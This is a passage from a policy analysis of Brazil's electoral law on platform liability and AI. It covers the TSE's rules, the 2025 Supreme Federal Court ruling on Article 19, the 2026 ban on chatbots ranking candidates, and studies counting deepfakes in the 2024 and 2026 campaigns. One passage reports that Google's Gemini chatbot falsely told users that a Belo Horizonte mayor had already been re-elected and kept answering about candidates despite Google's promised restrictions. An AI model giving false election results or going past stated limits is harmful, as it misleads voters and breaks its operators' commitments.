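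The duty of care provides a better defence. Article 19 protected a company from paying damages for what somebody else had said. A duty of care covers the platform's own conduct, such as what it recommends, which advertisements it sells and whether anyone reads complaints, so it doesn't make the platform answer for a user's words. Mendes and Junquilho (2026), in *Integridade da Informação nas Eleições e Plataformas Digitais*, develop this preventive approach into co-regulation with compliance plans. Their recommendations include governance, public reporting and due process in moderation. *Entre o discurso e a prática*, which draws on research at the same institute, IDP, also treats the TSE's rules as the start of a co-regulation model and examines how the court can enforce them.

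This argument justifies most of Article 9-D. It fits Article 9-E less well, because there a company is liable for a single post that stayed up, even if it shows that its system works well as a whole. Supporters can still say that damages awarded after an election don't restore a lost vote, so the duty has to apply while the post is circulating. That is a strong reason to have such a rule, but it doesn't settle who has the authority to write it.

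In October 2022, days before the presidential runoff, the Supreme Federal Court refused to suspend a resolution that let the TSE's president extend removal orders to identical posts without a new lawsuit. The precedent supports the TSE's position, but that resolution still relied on a judicial decision, and Article 9-E does not. The justices who sit on both courts would also ordinarily hear a challenge to the TSE's rules, a dual role that Tech Policy Press criticises.

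### The 2025 decision on Article 19

On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court ruled, by eight votes to three, that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional because it did not protect fundamental rights and democracy well enough. Nunes Marques, later the TSE's president, dissented. Until Congress passes a new law, a platform can owe damages if it leaves up a crime or other unlawful act after a complaint. Liability for attacks on a person's honour still requires a court order. For paid promotion and networks of bots, the court presumes liability unless the platform shows that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.

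The ruling also created a duty of care against the mass circulation of content involving certain serious crimes. A platform is liable under this duty only for systemic failure, which makes it milder than Article 9-E, under which a single post can be enough.

The Supreme Federal Court's justices, or their staff, probably copied part of their list from the electoral rules. ARTIGO 19 (2025), the free-expression organisation, whose name is unrelated to the Brazilian statute, pointed out that the Court's published text cites Article 296 of the Penal Code instead of Article 286, on incitement. Article 9-E contains the same wrong number.

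The ruling greatly weakened the argument from the Marco Civil. It made an exception for electoral legislation and the TSE's own rules, so a platform can no longer simply argue that Article 19 overrides Article 9-E. The argument from the Elections Law still stands, because the exception does not settle what happens when the TSE's rules go further than the legislation they are supposed to carry out.

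The general law still gives the mayor little help with the video of the flooded avenue. A missing label is not one of the grave crimes, and if the mayor's complaint is really about reputation, it needs a court order. If the challenger had paid to promote the video, the presumption of liability might help, but the mayor would first have to show that the video was unlawful, and it is unlawful only because it lacks the label. A claim against the platform would therefore still depend on the TSE's rules.

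### What the 2026 rules added

The court kept joint liability for platforms when it revised its rules in March 2026. Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026), in *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, found both important advances and problems in the new text. The blackout around election day gave platforms another, time-dependent category of content to watch for.

The bigger change was a rule that companies may not let their chatbots rank or recommend candidates, even when a user asks. João Victor Archegas, a lawyer and researcher at ITS Rio, told Courthouse News that the resolutions significantly expanded regulation by placing direct obligations on AI companies as well as social networks.

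Article 19 protected companies from liability for content that other people created, such as users' posts, but a company can hardly claim that protection for an answer its own chatbot wrote. The TSE's weak point here is that no statute covers the subject. Another specialist interviewed by Courthouse News called AI in campaigns "largely uncharted territory because there is no clear legal framework".

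The ban is also hard to apply in borderline cases. A voter who asks for the best candidate is seeking a recommendation. If a voter asks which candidates would cut fuel taxes, the request is for information, but a chatbot that lists three of them by how strongly they support the cut has produced something close to a ranking. A company can refuse all such questions, but it would then withhold facts that voters could use. Judging by ITS Rio's test in May, the companies had not gone that far. The ban does not address wrong answers about where to vote, the danger that Souza and his co-authors had raised.

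The Rio Times' *Brazil Election A.I. Rules Tighten but Leave Key Gaps* reports legal experts' complaints that enforcement fell on social media rather than AI developers, that the rules on private messaging remained unclear and that the fines were too low to deter abuse. This seems to contradict Archegas, but the two assessments are compatible if they concern different conduct. A chatbot company must control what its product says about candidates, but when somebody uses a video generator to forge a speech, the network where the video appears is mainly responsible for finding and removing it. Tech Policy Press adds that the rules leave out AI companions, which can discuss politics with a user in private, and wearable devices such as smart glasses, a particular concern during voting.

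Some of the work now relies on voluntary cooperation. Diarra (2026) reported in *Brazil* that the TSE and Google launched a campaign on 26 August 2026 to persuade candidates to register with Likeness ID, YouTube's tool for detecting deepfakes. The tool could shorten the gap between posting and complaint, where platforms and campaigns lose most of their time. It can't determine whether a video is campaign material or realistic enough to meet the court's definition of a deepfake, so someone still has to watch the video and decide.

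## How AI was used in the 2024 and 2026 campaigns

The municipal elections of October 2024, in which voters in 5,568 municipalities chose mayors and councillors, were the first under the AI rules. Researchers who searched for deepfakes found far fewer than many people had expected. In 2026, fact-checkers following the general election found more than 500 in about six weeks, but they used a different search method, so comparing the two results is a poor way to measure how much deepfake use grew.

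### What researchers found in 2024

DFRLab ran the broadest search for deepfakes, from 1 May to 27 October. No tool could reliably detect synthetic content across platforms, so the researchers tracked mentions of "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence" in Portuguese on websites, blogs and social networks. They also analysed messages from 290 public WhatsApp groups about politics and followed 815 official profiles of mayoral candidates in the state capitals.

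The final count was 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes in 67 cities, about 1% of the municipalities that voted. Most were videos, but 17 were audio clips. Twenty-seven accused a candidate of a crime or other misconduct, often in the form of a supposed leak. Ten imitated journalists or news programmes. Two candidates themselves posted videos in which a fake William Bonner, then the anchor of *Jornal Nacional*, promoted their campaigns. A TikTok video misrepresented Jair Bolsonaro's position, unlike the 2026 video in support of his son. It showed him endorsing Pablo Marçal for mayor of São Paulo when he was backing Marçal's opponent.

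This method misses any fake that nobody recognised or discussed in public. WhatsApp had the most cases, 25, even though the researchers could read only public groups, so private chats may well have held many more. Small towns were also hard to cover, because the list of candidates' profiles included only the state capitals. A clip from elsewhere was counted only if somebody wrote about it or posted it where the researchers were looking. One such clip came from Igarapé do Meio, in Maranhão, where someone altered a television report about fraud in other towns so that it accused the local government.

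The method can also overcount deepfakes, since an alleged deepfake may be a real recording or an ordinary edit. DFRLab could not obtain the original material in about a fifth of the cases.

The AI observatory run by Aláfia Lab and Data Privacy Brasil searched platforms, news reports and fact-checks from 16 August to 31 October. Its researchers found isolated cases, most of which attracted little attention. They judged that the most damaging false story of the first round used a manipulated image made with little use of AI. Candidates used AI mainly to save money. In their advertisements on Meta's platforms, they used it most often for campaign jingles, which suited council candidates with small budgets.

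This search picked up ordinary uses of AI, such as jingles, that a search for accusations would miss because people don't usually call them deepfakes. But it relied partly on journalists and fact-checkers, who pay more attention to large cities and to material that is already public. They could easily miss a recording that 300 people heard in one town, even though it could matter in a council race decided by a few dozen votes. The observatory also found that labelling was inconsistent. Bruno Reis's dancing videos carried a "made with AI" label on Instagram but not on TikTok, and Marçal posted an unlabelled deepfake on X.

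Google's Gemini chatbot gave users the false answer that Fuad Noman had already won re-election as mayor of Belo Horizonte, when he still had to face a runoff. Google had promised to restrict the chatbot's answers about politics, but Gemini still gave information on candidates in six of the 15 state capitals with runoffs.

Santano reported on a smaller project by election observers from Transparência Eleitoral Brasil. The observers studied short TikTok videos because Meta had shut down CrowdTangle, a free tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Between 4 September and 28 October they searched for keywords, followed 975 accounts belonging to candidates, influencers and news outlets, and took leads from the AI observatory. They ran the videos through a detection tool and ended up with 20 suspected items. Most were humorous or satirical, and none had a broad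 impact.

Santano concluded that the TSE's rules were, at this early stage, in line with the technical debate. Twenty hand-picked videos from one platform are weak evidence for this conclusion. The results also don't independently confirm the observatory's, because the two projects shared leads. The choice of TikTok probably also affected the results. Satire made up only eight of DFRLab's 78 cases, and only three of the 78 spread mainly on TikTok. Someone who wants to circulate a fake confession has good reason to prefer WhatsApp, where outsiders are less likely to see it and object.

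Even when researchers found similar material, they classified it differently. A fake video showed Marçal hugging his opponent Tabata Amaral during a televised debate, surrounded by red hearts. DFRLab put it among the deepfakes that misled voters about political events, and the observatory treated it as disinformation. Santano regarded videos about a supposed romance between the two as clearly satirical. A count of "deceptive" deepfakes therefore depends partly on which videos the researcher considers satire.

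### How local judges applied the rules

The TSE wrote the rules, but local judges and the regional courts (TREs) applied them to the municipal campaigns. The observatory collected 60 decisions from 16 August to 7 October that contained the term "artificial intelligence". According to Data Privacy Brasil, the outcomes varied with the quality of the manipulation and its potential to deceive.

Judges usually allowed crude fakes to stay up. A judge in Tauá, Ceará, found that a video with a flying saucer was plainly playful and artificial. In São Paulo, a judge refused to remove a picture of a candidate in a jail cell because it was obviously unreal, and a judge in Cambará, Paraná, compared another crude manipulation to satire. One decision stated that "a high degree of digital manipulation is necessary to justify judicial intervention". These judges in effect applied a realism test two years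 before the TSE adopted one.

The duty to label AI content, by contrast, does not depend on deception. In Teresina, in Piauí, a judge suspended a candidate's broadcast because it didn't disclose that AI had produced the music. An undisclosed song could therefore come off the air while a picture of an opponent behind bars stayed up. If AI made that picture, it needed a notice too, however crude it was.

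Judges sometimes disagreed about the same image. In Gravataí, Rio Grande do Sul, a council candidate posted a picture of a mayoral candidate and his running mate as clowns, with a complaint about the local health service. The two men called it a deepfake and asked the court to cancel the council candidate's registration. One judge ordered the picture's removal, but a second later decided that it was "not a deepfake, but rather a crude montage", as DFRLab reported. A simpler reason to reject the deepfake claim was that the resolution's deepfake paragraph covers only audio and video.

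Realistic audio was much harder to judge. Before the runoff in Fortaleza, a recording circulated on WhatsApp in which a voice like candidate André Fernandes's talked about pouring money into the hands of pastors and community leaders. Fernandes said it was a deepfake and blamed his opponent. The fact-checking project Comprova consulted two experts. One found signs of artificial generation, editing or imitation in the rhythm and intonation, and the other concluded that the voice was Fernandes's. Detection websites also gave conflicting results.

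A judge in such a case has to act within days on evidence that specialists can't agree on. Leaving up a fake recording harms the candidate, while removing a real one hides possible vote-buying from the public. A realism test doesn't help, because everyone accepts that the recording sounds real. Such a test mostly settles easy cases, in which voters were unlikely to be fooled anyway.

Other researchers have studied the rulings more systematically. IDP's *Construindo Consensos* collects TRE decisions on deepfakes from the 2024 elections. Ingrid Borges de Azevedo, at the University of Brasília, analysed 101 TRE rulings to identify the targets, the parties, the content and the grounds on which judges found a deepfake. Court records are good evidence of how judges reason, but they leave out victims who never sued. DFRLab found that 49 of its 78 cases had reached the authorities. The share is probably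 lower for deepfakes in general, because complaints make cases easier to find.

### Sexual deepfakes of women candidates

Underreporting is a particular concern with sexual deepfakes because a woman who complains may draw more attention to the images. DFRLab identified five women candidates targeted with them, in Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo, Bauru and Taubaté. The observatory also counted at least five cases, all in the Southeast. Both counts depend heavily on public complaints and news coverage, so they may have missed cases elsewhere.

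In early September, Amaral took legal action after someone added her face to images of an adult actress. An account on X also posted two fake pictures of her, one in a swimsuit and one with Playboy bunny ears. The post received 2,200 likes.

The deepfake ban is a weak remedy for this, because many of the fakes are images rather than videos and anonymous users have no candidacy to lose. The Electoral Code's offence of political violence against women fits better. Santano pointed out that it could apply even to the satirical videos about Amaral and Marçal, whether or not they were made with AI.

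Azevedo describes deepfakes as a new form of the political violence that women have suffered for years. In *Deepfakes, Democracy, and Gender-Based Political Violence*, a study of the São Paulo elections, Dias argues that inadequate rules and slow institutions make the harm worse. Delay is especially serious because a candidate cannot recover the weeks she spent dealing with the images, even if they are removed after the election.

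### The 2026 campaign

AI fakes were becoming more common before the 2026 campaign began. Lupa found roughly four times as many cases in 2025 as in 2024, an increase of 308% (Agência Brasil, *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025*, 2026). In the months before official campaigning, Flávio Bolsonaro and his party led the political use of deepfakes, according to the AI observatory's survey (Motta, *Flávio e PL lideram uso político de deepfakes na pré-campanha, revela levantamento*, *Veja*, 2026). President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was seeking re-election, was the target of one in four AI items in the same period (Jornal de Brasília, *Lula foi alvo de 1 em cada 4 conteúdos com IA publicados*, 2026).

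The most detailed figures for the campaign itself come from VigIA, a project that Lupa ran with an AI laboratory at the University of Campinas. The team collected suspicious political posts, ran them through three detection tools and had researchers review the results. Bezerra (2026), in *Deepfakes são maioria entre conteúdos de IA publicados antes das eleições*, reported that the team logged 1,941 suspicious items from 16 August to 28 September and analysed 972 of them. It confirmed the use of AI in 920 and classed 554 of those, or 60%, as deepfakes. Fake journalists reading false news and fabricated celebrity endorsements of candidates were among the most common types.

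Only 371 of the 920 AI items carried a label. Most of the unlabelled items and deepfakes came from outside the campaigns: candidates and parties posted 75 of the 549 unlabelled items and 29 of the 554 deepfakes. Official campaign accounts posted 24.5% of all the AI items, or about 225. On these figures, roughly a third of the official items lacked a label, compared with about two-thirds of the rest, and around 13% were deepfakes, compared with about three-quarters of the rest.

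One would expect this pattern if the threat of losing a candidacy deters campaigns but does little to deter anonymous users. It doesn't prove that the rules caused the difference, since campaigns also have reputations to protect and may want jingles and graphics more than fake celebrities. They can also leave riskier material to supporters. Beatriz Farrugia, who led the VigIA report and wrote DFRLab's 2024 study, said that anonymous accounts and avatars make it difficult to identify who is responsible.

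The 554 items were not necessarily all illegal. Lupa's category, unlike the TSE's, included still images. About a quarter of the AI items were humour or satire, and some of the deepfakes among them may have been too unrealistic to meet the definition the TSE adopted on 1 September.

By 24 October, the eve of the runoff, the count had reached 1,423 AI posts, 54% of them unlabelled, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Study Finds 1,423 AI Election Posts* (2026). The unlabelled share had been 60% in late September, so fewer than half of the posts added after that lacked a label. Labelling may have improved, but the team had started October with a backlog of almost 1,000 suspicious items, so some of the added posts could have been weeks old.

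### Why the counts don't measure prevalence or votes

The 60% figure is the share of deepfakes among AI items that were collected because they looked suspicious, not among all campaign posts. If Brazilians had published a million campaign posts in those six weeks, 554 deepfakes would have been about 0.06% of them. The actual number of posts is unknown, as is the number of deepfakes that VigIA missed.

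The 60% figure also depends on how the team found its material. The share of deepfakes would be pushed up because a video of a famous presenter praising a candidate attracts suspicion more easily than an AI-made street scene, but pushed down if the most convincing fakes attracted no suspicion at all. To estimate how common deepfakes were, researchers would need a random sample of all campaign posts, including those that looked ordinary, and they would still have no access to private messages.

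The counts of 78 cases in 2024 and 554 in 2026 come from different methods and different kinds of election, so they can't be compared to measure how much more common deepfakes became. The 2024 figure comes from a search for public discussion of deepfakes in local races and includes unproven allegations. The 2026 figure comes from collecting and testing posts during a general election with a presidential contest. A real increase is still very likely, because the technology had become cheaper and better.

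None of the studies measured an effect on votes. To do that, researchers would have to know who saw a clip, whether those people believed it, and how they would have voted otherwise. They can't learn any of this from likes and shares, and a supporter who shares a fake may have decided how to vote long before.

Capoccia (2026) reported in *Le elezioni in Brasile sono sempre un laboratorio per la disinformazione* that Lula won the runoff on 25 October, and that Flávio Bolsonaro refused to concede and said he would seek to have the vote annulled. Lula appeared in 379 of the 920 items in Lupa's September count, twice as many as his opponent, and a third of those 379 attacked his candidacy. The election result doesn't show whether he would have won by more without them.
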